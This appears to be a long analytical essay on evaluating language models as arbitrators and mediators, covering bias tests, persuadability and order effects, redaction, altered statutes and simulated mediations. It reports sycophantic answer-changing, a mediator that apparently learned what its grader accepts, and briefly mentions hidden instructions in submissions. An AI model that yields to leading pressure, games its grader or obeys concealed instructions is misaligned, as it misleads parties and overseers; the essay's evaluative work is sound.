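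The flip rate follows from two other published figures. GPT-5.4 was right on both versions of a pair 80.8% of the time and right on 85.2% of individual versions. A pair with one right answer counts as half right in the 85.2% figure and as wrong in the 80.8% figure, so the share of such pairs is 2 × (85.2 − 80.8), or about 9%. The same calculation gives about 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, which has a lower score. The identity of the parties therefore affected the higher-scoring model more. Random variation between runs probably explains little of this, since GPT-5.4 gave the same answer 99.5% of the time when *TriBench-Ko* repeated other questions unchanged.

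A 9% flip rate in the case summaries would be serious in a system like the AAA's, because parties who corrected a wrong summary would have no reason to suspect that their names had caused the error.

### A famous employer and a tenant's dialect

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models from 2025 an employment discrimination claim and changed only the employer's prestige. The models awarded 1.6 to 3.1 times as much compensation when the employer was prestigious. In the human benchmark that Liu used, the ratio was 3.

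This is a small study with ten runs per version, and the results were erratic. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Prestige may also be relevant. People at famous firms are often paid more, so they may lose more when the firm discriminates against them, and a higher award could be reasonable if the file doesn't give their salary. A cleaner test would state the lost pay so that the model doesn't have to estimate it.

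In housing, researchers have looked more at who gets a tenancy than at disputes between landlords and tenants. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) studies whether dialect affects how models make the kinds of judgement that decide who gets a home, such as whether a tenant seems reliable. Landlords already use language models to screen tenants' messages and summarise applications. According to the paper, no known deployment guidelines require a test for dialect bias first. The same dialect would appear in an arbitration if a tenant's emails about a broken boiler were submitted as evidence.

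### Taking the names out

The obvious remedy is to remove the names before the model reads the file. In the Czech study, this more or less eliminated the gap in GPT-5 nano and reduced it in Haiku and Gemini. Removing names is cheap and loses almost no legally relevant information, since an arbitrator can decide who cracked a worktop without knowing anyone's name.

Many of JudiFair's other triggers are even easier to remove. The institution doesn't need to tell an AI arbitrator the human arbitrator's age or politics, or the lawyers' religion. It can also leave out the size of the tribunal and other administrative details that hint at how serious the case is.

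The parties' traits are harder to hide. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used language models to infer American voters' race from their names and, optionally, their location. Removing the names but leaving the street address therefore removes only part of the information. Writing style is another clue. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) asked several models 100 legal questions and measured whether some groups of users got more legally advantageous answers. Arbitration files are full of the parties' emails, and rewriting them to disguise the author would be tampering with evidence.

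Some clues to a party's identity are also relevant to the decision. Parental leave suggests that Parent2 is the mother, but it also shows who looked after the children when they were small, which a court may want to know. If someone claims that an employer dismissed her for being pregnant, the pregnancy can't be left out because the claim depends on it.

An institution can measure how well its redaction works by having a separate model predict the hidden details. If the model is given 200 redacted files, half from women and half from men, and identifies the sex correctly in about 100, the redaction has probably worked. If it gets 130 right, too many clues remain. That wouldn't prove that the AI arbitrator uses them, so the next step is to compare its decisions on pairs of files that differ in one clue, such as which parent took parental leave. That difference may properly change the result,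 and someone with legal judgement would have to decide by how much.

Redaction can also hide unfairness, because an institution that deletes the parties' sex and nationality can no longer check whether women or foreigners lose more often. It should keep those details in a separate file that auditors can access but the model and the arbitrator cannot. The arbitrator who corrects the anonymous draft should not know the parties' names either, because the names can still affect the award at that stage.

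## Does the better advocate win? Tests of persuasion and speaking order

Removing the parties' names from a file doesn't remove differences in how well they argue. Suppose the builder hires a construction lawyer and the owner writes her own reply about the cracked worktop. A hearing would be pointless if arguments couldn't change the arbitrator's decision. But if the lawyer would have won for either side, the facts about the kitchen had little effect on the result.

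Suttle and Lillis want judges to be open to persuasion without always favouring the more skilful advocate. They built an experiment to measure persuadability, which is how much a decision depends on who argues the case when the law and the facts stay the same.

### Four advocates and twenty judges

The experiment used 15 appeals on which real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Because these appeals have no agreed answer, Suttle and Lillis measured how much the result depended on the advocate.

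The advocates were also language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). For each appeal, each model wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side, for a total of 1,200 arguments across all appeals. For half of the arguments, the model had only the facts and the legal question, while for the other half it also had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate, and named the winner. The 20 judge configurations formed ten pairs of identical or closely related models, with one of each pair set to reason more before answering than the other. Each configuration decided about 1,200 trials. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate had the stronger side about half the time, and the merits of the cases should average out.

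For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, the judge's pairwise persuadability is:

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, the score is 50 / 200, or 0.25. This equals the better advocate's win rate minus 50%. The score is 0 if the advocates do equally well and 0.5 if one always wins.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the better advocate in a typical pair won between 58% and 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63% of trials before the least persuadable judge and over 90% before DeepSeek's chat model. Before DeepSeek's model, a party with the weakest advocate would win fewer than ten of 100 evenly balanced disputes against a party with the strongest.

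The averages slightly overstate the effect. The formula leaves out which advocate won more, so chance differences between pairs add up instead of canceling. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04. Every configuration scored significantly above chance, but part of the lowest score is noise.

More importantly, Suttle and Lillis have not yet run the test on experienced lawyers or judges. Good advocates presumably win more often before human tribunals too, since clients pay extra for them. Until someone measures how much more often, a 63% win rate can't count as a pass or a fail.

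### Firm judgment or guesswork

Both good and bad judges can score close to zero on a test of how much the advocate's skill affects the outcome. A judge who forms a view of the law and keeps to it would score this low, but so would two judges who shouldn't be deciding disputes: one who tosses a coin and one who always finds for whichever side comes first.

Suttle and Lillis ran one-sided trials to tell such judges apart. They asked each model to decide a case from the facts alone, then asked again with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side that had lost. A model with a firm view should usually keep its answer, while one that can't evaluate arguments will tend to accept whatever it reads, because it sees no opposing argument.

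The table compares six of the configurations. The last column comes from a further test, which exchanged the order of the two sides.

| Judge | Score with two advocates | Changed its answer after a one-sided argument | Changed the winner when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
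| DeepSeek chat | 0.19 | 76% | 16% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 58% |

(Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by the time of the later tests, so the last two columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

When only one side had an advocate, Gemini mostly kept its answer, while Magistral gave way almost every time (86%), although the two look equally hard to persuade when both sides have advocates. Some of Magistral's changes are noise, since it gave its usual answer only 71% of the time with no arguments at all, but noise can't account for a rate that high. DeepSeek chat distinguished between the advocates better than most judges and followed the stronger one, so hiring a good lawyer would help most in front of DeepSeek chat.

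When the large commercial models consistently preferred one side of an appeal, that side had won in court only 36% to 55% of the time, depending on the configuration. This is not a serious criticism of the models on questions that split real judges, but it does mean that testing whether a model resists advocacy can't replace testing the quality of its decisions.

The one-sided trials are also relevant to disputes where only one party takes part, such as the default cases in British Columbia's tribunal. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, an arbitrator may continue without a silent respondent but may not treat the silence as an admission. A model that changes its answer four times out of five after one argument would give an absent owner very little protection. An institution should therefore also test its system on undefended claims, including some that ought to fail.

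### What made the winning arguments better

Whether persuadability is a fault depends on what persuades the arbitrator. An advocate helps the arbitrator reach a better decision by finding a relevant exception in the contract, but not by making the same points in smoother prose.

Suttle and Lillis reasoned that if content mattered most, giving both advocates the real lawyers' arguments should help the weaker one catch up. Average persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 configurations, but never by a statistically significant amount. DeepSeek chat still favored the strongest advocate over the weakest about nine times in ten.

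They also had each advocate argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy able to draw on the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, though its win rates were only 51% to 68%. The paper's p-value of 0.004 for eight wins out of eight is too low, because it treats the results as independent when the four judges appear to have read the same arguments. Content does seem to matter, especially for GPT-4o, which gained more from the lawyers' arguments than GPT-5.1 did. But most of GPT-5.1's advantage remains unexplained. It could come from style, or from choosing the right points and developing them well, which is a legitimate part of a lawyer's job.

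The models were usually less persuadable on the Irish cases than on the American ones, but this result is harder to interpret. Suttle and Lillis take it as tentative evidence that the content of an argument matters, because models know more American law and can better recognise a good American argument. However, they had also suggested that a model would be more persuadable where it knew less law, so they could have explained either result. With five cases per country, the difference could also come from the particular cases.

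Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the models did, but unlike the models, neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The models may be responding to something that people don't value, but the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and two people choosing at random would agree on about 90. Their ratings are too inconsistent to show that the models are wrong, and experienced judges might have been more consistent.

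The number of arguments had opposite effects on different models. When one submission made more points than the other, it won 59% of the time when one version of Qwen3-8B decided the case and 43% when one version of Gemini 3 Pro did. A lawyer who knew which model would decide the case could pad or trim the submission to suit it. These figures depend on Claude Sonnet 4.5's count of the points in each submission, and such counts are hard to make. Two research assistants who tried it on 50 submissions agreed on the count for only one.

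Formatting can sway AI judges even when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers to general questions. The answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises research showing that rich formatting and fake references sway human judges as well as models. An arbitration institution can easily remove the formatting advantage by converting every submission to the same plain layout, but it would have to check the references one by one.

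### Who goes first

Researchers first noticed position bias when they used language models to grade chatbots' answers. According to *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), the MT-Bench study reported it in 2023, and later work found that changing the order of two answers could alter the verdicts of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Shi and colleagues studied 15 models and found that the bias varied with the model and the task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, which suggests that close disputes are most at risk. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs after the answers swapped places.

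Soumik concluded from more recent tests that position bias is now negligible. Those tests used pairs of identical answers, where a model allowed to declare a tie can easily avoid choosing. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) also found only ties between identical texts, but order affected the results once one text contained what looked like citations. Arbitration differs from tests on identical answers because opposing submissions are never identical and an arbitrator usually can't declare a tie.

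Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of speaking order on legal disputes by rerunning the 232 trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the two sides swapped. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. They count eight configurations with a significant preference for one position, but their published p-values support only seven, because the p-value for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.743. Three of the seven, both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and one version of Qwen3-32B, favoured the side that went second.

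*BayesJudge* (2026), in which three models compared summaries of texts, confirms the result for Haiku. Of Haiku's 908 verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries, 794 favoured the second summary and one favoured the first. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 such verdicts and showed little preference for either position.

The test in the legal experiment may be too lenient. It checks whether the first side won about half of all trials, but most of those trials would have had the same winner in either order. The sign test is more sensitive because it uses only the decisions that changed. If the published shares cover both orders, about 36 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 42 changed decisions went to the side that came second. That is far too lopsided for chance, although the paper reports no significant bias for this model. By the same calculation, 14 of the 20 configurations would have a significant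 position bias.

However, not all of the changed decisions are due to the order. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs of the same question could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases. That is more than the 11% that changed when the order did. Suttle and Lillis say that order mattered substantially more than noise in almost all cases, but they compare the changes with the share of usual answers instead of the rate at which two runs disagree. A fair comparison would rerun the same arguments in the same order.

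GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed the winner in 58% of trials when the speaking order was reversed, more often than a coin toss would, yet it chose the first side 51% of the time. The most likely explanation is that it tended to choose the first side in some cases and the second in others. An auditor who looked only at the overall share would miss this effect of speaking order.

Order affects people as well. Earlier research cited by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* found that presentation order influences what people pay attention to and choose. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors also held on to their early impressions.

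### Deciding every dispute in both orders

A model has an advantage over a human arbitrator because it can decide the same dispute twice, with no memory of the first run. The institution runs the dispute once with the builder's submissions first and once with the owner's first, and accepts the result if both runs agree. A reply makes little sense before the statement it answers, so the simplest solution is to keep each side's papers together, label them with their dates, and swap the order of the two bundles.

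Systems that grade chatbots usually record a tie when the two runs disagree. Soumik found that this rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human graders by 4.7 percentage points on ordinary questions, some of which the graders had also marked as ties. But when one answer is clearly better, a tie is always wrong, so the rule can discard a correct verdict along with a biased one.

Somebody has to win a money claim, even when the system's decision is unstable. One option is to find that the claimant has failed to prove the case. That has some basis in law when the parties disagree about a fact, such as whether the worktop was cracked before the builder left, but no party carries a burden of proof on what the contract means. The rule would also make every unstable decision a win for the respondent. Awarding half the sum would be worse, because it would encourage people to bring weak claims.

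It is better to send the dispute to a human arbitrator, who should be told that the model reached both results and shown the reasons for each. Seeing two opposite drafts would probably also reduce automation bias, because the arbitrator would have no single recommendation to approve. At GPT-5.1's rate of 17%, about one in six hard disputes would go to a human, and easier disputes should need this less often.

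Agreement between the two runs proves little if the model is erratic in general, since two coin flips match half the time. If a model changes the winner in 58% of trials, its decisions in the other 42% are no more trustworthy, and the institution should replace the model instead of sending the contradictory cases to a human. The method also can't detect a mistake that the model makes in both speaking orders.

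### Altered law and leading questions

A party can also mislead the decision-maker about the law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to false legal texts. Its 1,127 multiple-choice questions cover how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when it had the genuine documents.

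The researchers then altered the documents, changing details such as dates, exceptions and the relationship between the two laws. Gemini's accuracy fell to 14.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The altered text therefore replaced a right answer with a wrong one on more than half of the questions, even though the instructions allowed the model to disregard documents that seemed misleading. Accuracy fell most on questions about implicit repeal, from 98.8% to 4.7%. Larger models did no better. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters scored 13.4% with the altered texts, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.8%.

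The paper presents this as a particular weakness in law, but its comparison with medicine supports that only for OpenAI's two open models. The other five were about as easy to mislead in medicine as in law, or easier. Deference may also explain only part of the result. A model that accurately reports the content of an altered regulation has read the text correctly, and it may have no good way to detect the change without access to the official version.

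In a real dispute, the other side could produce the genuine regulation. The experiment had no other side, so it shows what could happen when an opponent misses the alteration. A follow-up could give the model both versions, one from each party, and test which it adopts. The institution shouldn't rely on the model to identify the genuine text. Software can retrieve each cited law from the official database and compare it with the party's copy. This check would also have exposed the fictitious authorities in the Québec award.

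The person operating the system can also unintentionally mislead it. *TriBench-Ko* includes items in which a model checks a statement about a Korean judgment twice, once after a neutral question and once after a leading one. In one example, the Supreme Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning, and the leading version opens by asking whether the lower court's judgment isn't more persuasive. The 13 models averaged 0.645 out of 1 on these items, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.830.

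Like the scores on the benchmark's demographic items, these scores mix yielding with ordinary mistakes, and the same calculation separates the two. GPT-5.4 was right on both versions of 84.0% of pairs and on 86.8% of individual versions, so its answer changed in about 6% of pairs, compared with about 19% for GPT-4o. Both figures include any changes from wrong to right.

Suttle and Lillis found a related weakness in the Claude models, which changed their answers more often when the opposing argument came as a reply to their own earlier decision than when it came in a new request. In the one-sided trials, the rate rose from 11% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 29% to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when the argument came as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user,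 which models acquire when developers train them to be helpful.

This matters for the AAA's procedure, in which the arbitrator comments on the AI's analysis before the AI drafts the award. If the arbitrator asks whether the second change of plans really affected only the cupboard doors, a compliant model may say yes regardless of what is in the emails. The arbitrator would then take that answer as confirmation. It is safer for the arbitrator to ask neutrally for the evidence on both sides. An institution could measure the problem by having test arbitrators object to correct drafts.

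### People without lawyers

If an arbitrator favors the better advocate, people who have no advocate are hurt most. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Among tenants facing eviction in New York in 2013, 98% had no lawyer.

Such people often have a good case and present it badly. US judges and court clerks have complained of filings that omit important facts or bury them in a long story. In an experiment that Lou and Shin describe, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and retired judges rated the claims without knowing who wrote them. The judges rated the lay claims lower overall, although a few lay people did well and a few lawyers did badly.

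Models tend to have trouble with the same defects. Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. The accuracy of three older OpenAI models generally fell, and their ranking changed. The sample is small, and answering an exam question differs from deciding between two parties. Lou and Shin also cite research in which models given incomplete requests filled in the missing information 41% of the time without saying so. If the owner never mentions when she first reported the crack, a model that assumes a date may decide the case based on that date.

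An evaluator could measure this disadvantage with the persuadability formula. A lawyer and a lay person would each write a submission for both sides of 100 invented disputes between a builder and an owner. The system would decide each dispute twice, once with the lawyer acting for the builder and once with the lawyer acting for the owner. If the lawyer's side won 130 of the 200 decisions, the score would be |130 − 70| / 400, or 0.15. Human arbitrators should decide the same disputes, with each arbitrator seeing only one version of each dispute. An AI arbitrator that scored 0.15 where humans scored 0.25 would be an improvement for people who can't afford a lawyer.

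The system could also help by asking questions, as a good small-claims judge does. It might ask both parties when the owner first saw the crack and what each change of plans involved. Both sides would need to see the answers and have a chance to respond. Structured forms already collect some of this information, and they make elegant writing less of an advantage. Telling people to use a chatbot for their submissions is less reliable, because courts have already received filings from unrepresented people that cite invented cases.

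### Penalties for steering a model

A party can also hide instructions to the model in a submission, which is plainly manipulation because the other side can't see or answer them. Most attempts to influence a model are harder to classify. A lawyer who drops two weak points because the arbitrator dislikes long lists is doing competent work, and it isn't obvious why the same choice would be misconduct when the arbitrator is a model such as Gemini.

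Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, propose rules for a related problem, where a party asks a model how a contract would have dealt with a point it leaves open and offers the answer as evidence. The party would have to disclose the model and version, the prompt, the settings and any tools the model could use. The opponent could then run a competing query. Arbel and Hoffman want severe and visible sanctions for fabricated outputs, and compare underhanded steering of a model to bribing an expert.

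The comparison fits well when a party secretly rewords a prompt until the model gives the desired answer, then presents that answer as neutral. It fits less well when a party argues openly to an AI arbitrator, because the opponent can read the argument and reply. A workable rule might prohibit anything in a submission that works only if the other side or the human reviewer doesn't notice it. This would ban concealed text and altered statutes but still let the lawyer write a short brief.

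Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracts could name the model in advance, which would stop a party from shopping around for a favourable one after a dispute begins. But a party who knows the model can rehearse against it, and a company with hundreds of similar disputes will learn more from rehearsing than a householder with one. The institution could offset this by giving both parties the same access to a practice version. It should also keep the exact text that the model received in every case, since without it nobody could prove that a party had steered the decision.

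## AI mediators compared with human mediators

A mediator can't order anyone to pay but can influence which side concedes. In the kitchen dispute, the mediator chooses whose complaint to discuss first, whose figures to repeat and whom to ask for the next concession. If the mediator keeps asking the owner to concede, the owner may end up paying the full €12,000 under a settlement that looks entirely voluntary.

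### What neutrality requires

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice. In practice, the mediator should give both sides comparable attention, even if one is charming and the other rambles, and shouldn't press one harder than the other.

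A mediator who meets the parties separately must also keep what each one says confidential. If the builder says in private that he would take €9,000, the mediator may not pass this on "directly or indirectly" without his consent. The parties must also choose the settlement themselves, so each must be free to refuse and to leave, and must know enough to choose sensibly.

A settlement rate doesn't measure any of these things. A mediator can raise it by hinting at the builder's lowest figure or by wearing down an owner who is already tired of the dispute, and may lower it by reminding the owner that she can still go to court. The *Model Standards* forbid mediators to undermine a party's choice for the sake of higher settlement rates, and advise against fees that depend on the result.

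### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

The most direct comparison of AI and human mediators is *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026). The study recruited 164 people online to play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer had ordered it for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived, and wanted a refund. The seller replied that the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other.

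GPT-4o played every buyer. The two sides negotiated alone in 59 disputes, with another online recruit as mediator in 50, and with an AI mediator in 55. After each message, the AI mediator used GPT-5 mini to rate the need to step in, and GPT-5 wrote a message whenever the rating exceeded seven out of ten. The human mediators worked from almost the same instructions, which were to let the parties settle the matter themselves if possible, and to step in if the conversation became heated, got stuck or rested on a misunderstanding. Once the parties had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away.

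Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues according to how much they mattered. A party's score for a deal is:

points = Σ (weight of the issue × level achieved)

The level is 1 if the party got what it wanted on that issue and 0 if it didn't, with 0.5 for a partial refund. The AI buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 16 to having the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping its own review and 13 to an apology. The average seller gave 39 to avoiding a refund, 30 to having the buyer's review removed, 16 to keeping their own and 15 to an apology. Joint points are the two scores added together, and both parties score zero if the dispute ends without a deal.

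Some disputes offer more room for a good trade than others. Hale and Gratch measure this by comparing the two lists of weights, *b* for the buyer and *s* for the seller:

potential for joint gain = 1 − (*b* · *s*) ÷ (|*b*| × |*s*|)

*b* · *s* is the sum, over all issues, of the buyer's weight times the seller's, and |*b*| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared weights. The potential is 0 when both sides have the same priorities and would be 1 if they cared about entirely different issues. It is only 0.08 for a seller with the average weights. It rises to 0.59 for a seller who puts 70 points on removing the buyer's review and 10 on each other issue, because the buyer can get the refund while the seller gets the review removed.

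The formula handles apologies badly. If both sides cared only about getting an apology, the formula would give a potential of 0, even though they could apologise to each other and both score 100.

### What changed when an AI mediated

The parties walked away without a deal in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. Chance alone would often produce differences this large (p = 0.53). The 95% interval for the difference between AI and human mediators runs from about 30 percentage points fewer failures with AI to 8 points more, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether AI mediators settle more disputes. The failure rates are also high. In an earlier collection of conversations based on the same scenario, about one in five ended without a deal.

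The effect on emotion is clearer. GPT-4.1 scored the seller's messages before and after each intervention on a scale from 0 to 1. Average negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator but didn't change significantly with a human mediator. Some of the fall could have happened without any help, because angry people tend to calm down a little anyway and a mediator tends to step in when they are angriest. Hale and Gratch sensibly checked for this by having GPT-5 mini mark the moments in the unmediated disputes when it would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those moments.

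But the emotion scores are rough. The negative emotion score combines anger, fear and sadness, and GPT-4.1's scores correlated with people's at 0.58 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Mediators also don't always aim to calm people. In a survey that Hale and Gratch cite, most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely. An owner who has calmed down may also have stopped pressing a valid complaint.

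The AI mediators may have helped the parties find better deals. As the potential for joint gain rose, joint points rose faster with the AI than with human mediators, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.056). Since about half of the disputes scored zero, this could mean that the AI found better terms, or only that it settled more of the disputes with high potential for joint gain. Comparing the 29 settled disputes in the AI group with the 21 in the human group would help distinguish these explanations, but the result would be imprecise with so few cases.

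The mediators differed most in what they wrote. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, the AI proposed that the buyer either apologise in exchange for store credit and the removal of the seller's review, or return the jersey for a full refund. In a typical human message, the mediator told both sides that they would have to make "some compromises". Suggesting trades is a plausible cause of better deals, but Hale and Gratch did not test this.

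A mediator who proposes terms also moves closer to deciding the dispute. Practitioners call this evaluative mediation, as opposed to helping the parties talk, and Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may lean towards it. The owner of the kitchen might find a ready-made set of terms very useful, but she might also accept it because it looks like an official answer.

This comparison favors the AI, mostly because the human mediators were online recruits with a page of instructions. A professional would presumably suggest a trade more often than 7% of the time. The buyer was also an AI, and a GPT-5 mediator may be better at persuading GPT-4o than at persuading a person. If so, some of the gain came from one OpenAI model agreeing with another. The saved conversations would show which side gave way after each proposal.

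The human mediators also earned a bonus only if the parties reached an agreement, and the bonus grew with the share of the possible joint gain that the agreement achieved. The *Model Standards* advise against this kind of payment.

### Measuring neutrality in the same conversations

Hale and Gratch told their AI to be neutral but did not test whether it was. In disputes with more potential, sellers did significantly better with the AI mediator than with a human one (p = 0.04), while buyers did not (p = 0.16). This does not show that the AI favoured sellers, because the estimated effects, 0.39 for sellers and 0.27 for buyers, are too close to tell apart in a sample of this size.

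An evaluator could start by looking at how the parties divide the points. The table shows three hypothetical deals, calculated from the buyer's weights and the average seller's weights. In all three, both sides remove their reviews and apologise.

| Refund | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 45 | 131 |
| Partial | 58 | 65 | 122 |
| None | 29 | 84 | 113 |

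The full refund produces the most joint points because the buyer values the money more than the average seller does. It also gives the buyer nearly twice the seller's score. A mediator who aims for the highest total will therefore steer many of these disputes towards the buyer, even if the mediator has no prejudice against sellers. Joint points don't measure this imbalance, so a study should also report each side's share and compare it with the share in disputes without a mediator.

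Another useful measure is how often the mediator asks each side to make concessions. Hale and Gratch print two AI messages as examples of trade-offs, and both include an option in which the buyer pays to return the jersey, which wasn't one of the four issues. Two selected examples can't establish a pattern, but researchers could count the requests for concessions in all 55 disputes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI asked more of the seller in 28 disputes, more of the buyer in 12 and the same of both in 15. By the sign test, if the AI were equally likely to ask more of either side, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about 2% of the time.

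The mediator might still have a good reason to lean toward one side, for example if the sellers had made more extreme demands. To test whether an irrelevant trait affects the mediator's response, the evaluator could stop each saved conversation at the same point, make two copies that differ only in the seller's name, and compare the mediator's next message in each, before the two conversations can diverge.

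An evaluator has to plant a secret to test whether an AI mediator keeps confidences. In a dispute between a builder and a property owner, for example, the builder could tell the AI privately that he would accept €9,000 in one run and €11,000 in another, with everything else the same. If the AI's first proposal to the owner rises from €9,500 to €11,200, it has given away the builder's position without stating it. The evaluator would have to repeat each run several times, because proposals will vary even when the secret stays the same. Human mediators should take the same test, since any useful proposal draws on what both sides have said in private. Blind-bidding software largely avoids the problem, but it can't suggest non-monetary terms, such as a new worktop.

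The jersey experiment can't show whether a mediator pushed someone into a bad settlement, because walking away earned nothing and so every deal was at least as good as no deal. In a real dispute, the owner can wait for the builder to sue and may win. An experiment could reproduce this by giving each party points for walking away. If the seller would get 50 points that way, a mediator who persuades the seller to accept the full refund, worth 45 to the seller, would achieve a settlement and the highest joint score but leave the seller worse off.

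### When models play the parties and mark the results

Real mediations are confidential and recruiting people is slow, so several teams have used models to simulate the parties as well as the mediator. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system built from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The published cases left out the mediation conversations, so the team used DeepSeek-V3 to generate them, simulating both the mediator and the parties, and then to grade the outcomes. By varying how the parties behaved, the team produced more than 14,000 simulated mediations. In this selection of the results, every score except the acceptance rate runs from 0 to 100.

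| How the parties behave | All parties accept | Satisfaction | Consensus | Risk of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set style | 82% | 55 | 71 | 24 |
| All seek a solution that suits everyone | 99% | 61 | 76 | 19 |
| All put the other side first | 97% | 53 | 76 | 17 |
| All put themselves first | 11% | 35 | 33 | 64 |

When both parties put each other first, they almost always settled but were slightly less satisfied than parties with no set style, a result Chen and colleagues call surface-level consensus. A high settlement rate can therefore accompany lower satisfaction, though the satisfaction ratings here came from simulated parties. When only one party was accommodating, 88% of disputes settled and average satisfaction barely changed, but the accommodating party may have been unhappy and the other delighted. Reporting the two parties' scores separately would show whether the AI mediator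 protected the one who gave way easily.

Human experts agreed only partly with the model's grades. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement with the model was 0.67 for the risk of a lawsuit, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts agreed no better with one another about satisfaction. Experts also compared simulated mediations with versions that human experts had written for the same 20 disputes. On the mediator's awareness of fairness, they preferred the human version five times and the simulation twice, and called the rest a tie. Chen and colleagues conclude that their simulations are indistinguishable from real mediation on most criteria. But the human versions were reconstructions, and 20 disputes are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

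Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, used a model to rebuild 972 conversations from Chinese books of mediation cases. They argue that success rates are too crude and add a measure of how far the parties' attitudes move. A model places each party in one of four stages at the start and at the end, and the score for a case is:

average over the parties of (final stage − first stage)

The score is 1 whether the builder moves up two stages and the owner none, or each moves up one, so the measure can't show that the mediator worked on only one of them. It also treats movement towards a settlement as progress, even for a party with good reason to refuse.

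The measure helped expose a serious problem, which Wei and colleagues call short-cut resolution. They found that some AI mediators reached a superficial agreement without dealing with everyone's claims, because the model that judged success accepted it. Their own system shows a similar, worrying pattern. After training on rewards from an AI grader, its success rate rose from 77% to 91%, but the average movement of the parties rose only from 0.97 to 0.99. The same grader also seems to have judged success in the test, so the mediator may partly have learned what the grader accepts.

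Eight experienced human mediators checked some of the results, and they tended to consider cases resolved when there was more movement (a correlation of 0.74). But they read conversations led by a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, so their ratings can't show how many of the trained system's successes were real.

Some of the benchmark's 11 approved strategies would also trouble an American mediator. One involves enlisting a party's close friend, and another telling a young couple not to dwell on who was right. The strategies come from Chinese manuals, so a high score partly reflects how closely a model follows them.

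*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as mediators on 737 hostile Reddit threads. For each thread, three models proposed standards for a good intervention, a fourth merged them, and people checked the list. A model then scored the interventions. The 12 models averaged between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10, a range too narrow to separate them very well. GPT-5 had helped write the standards but scored no higher than the small open model Qwen3-4B.

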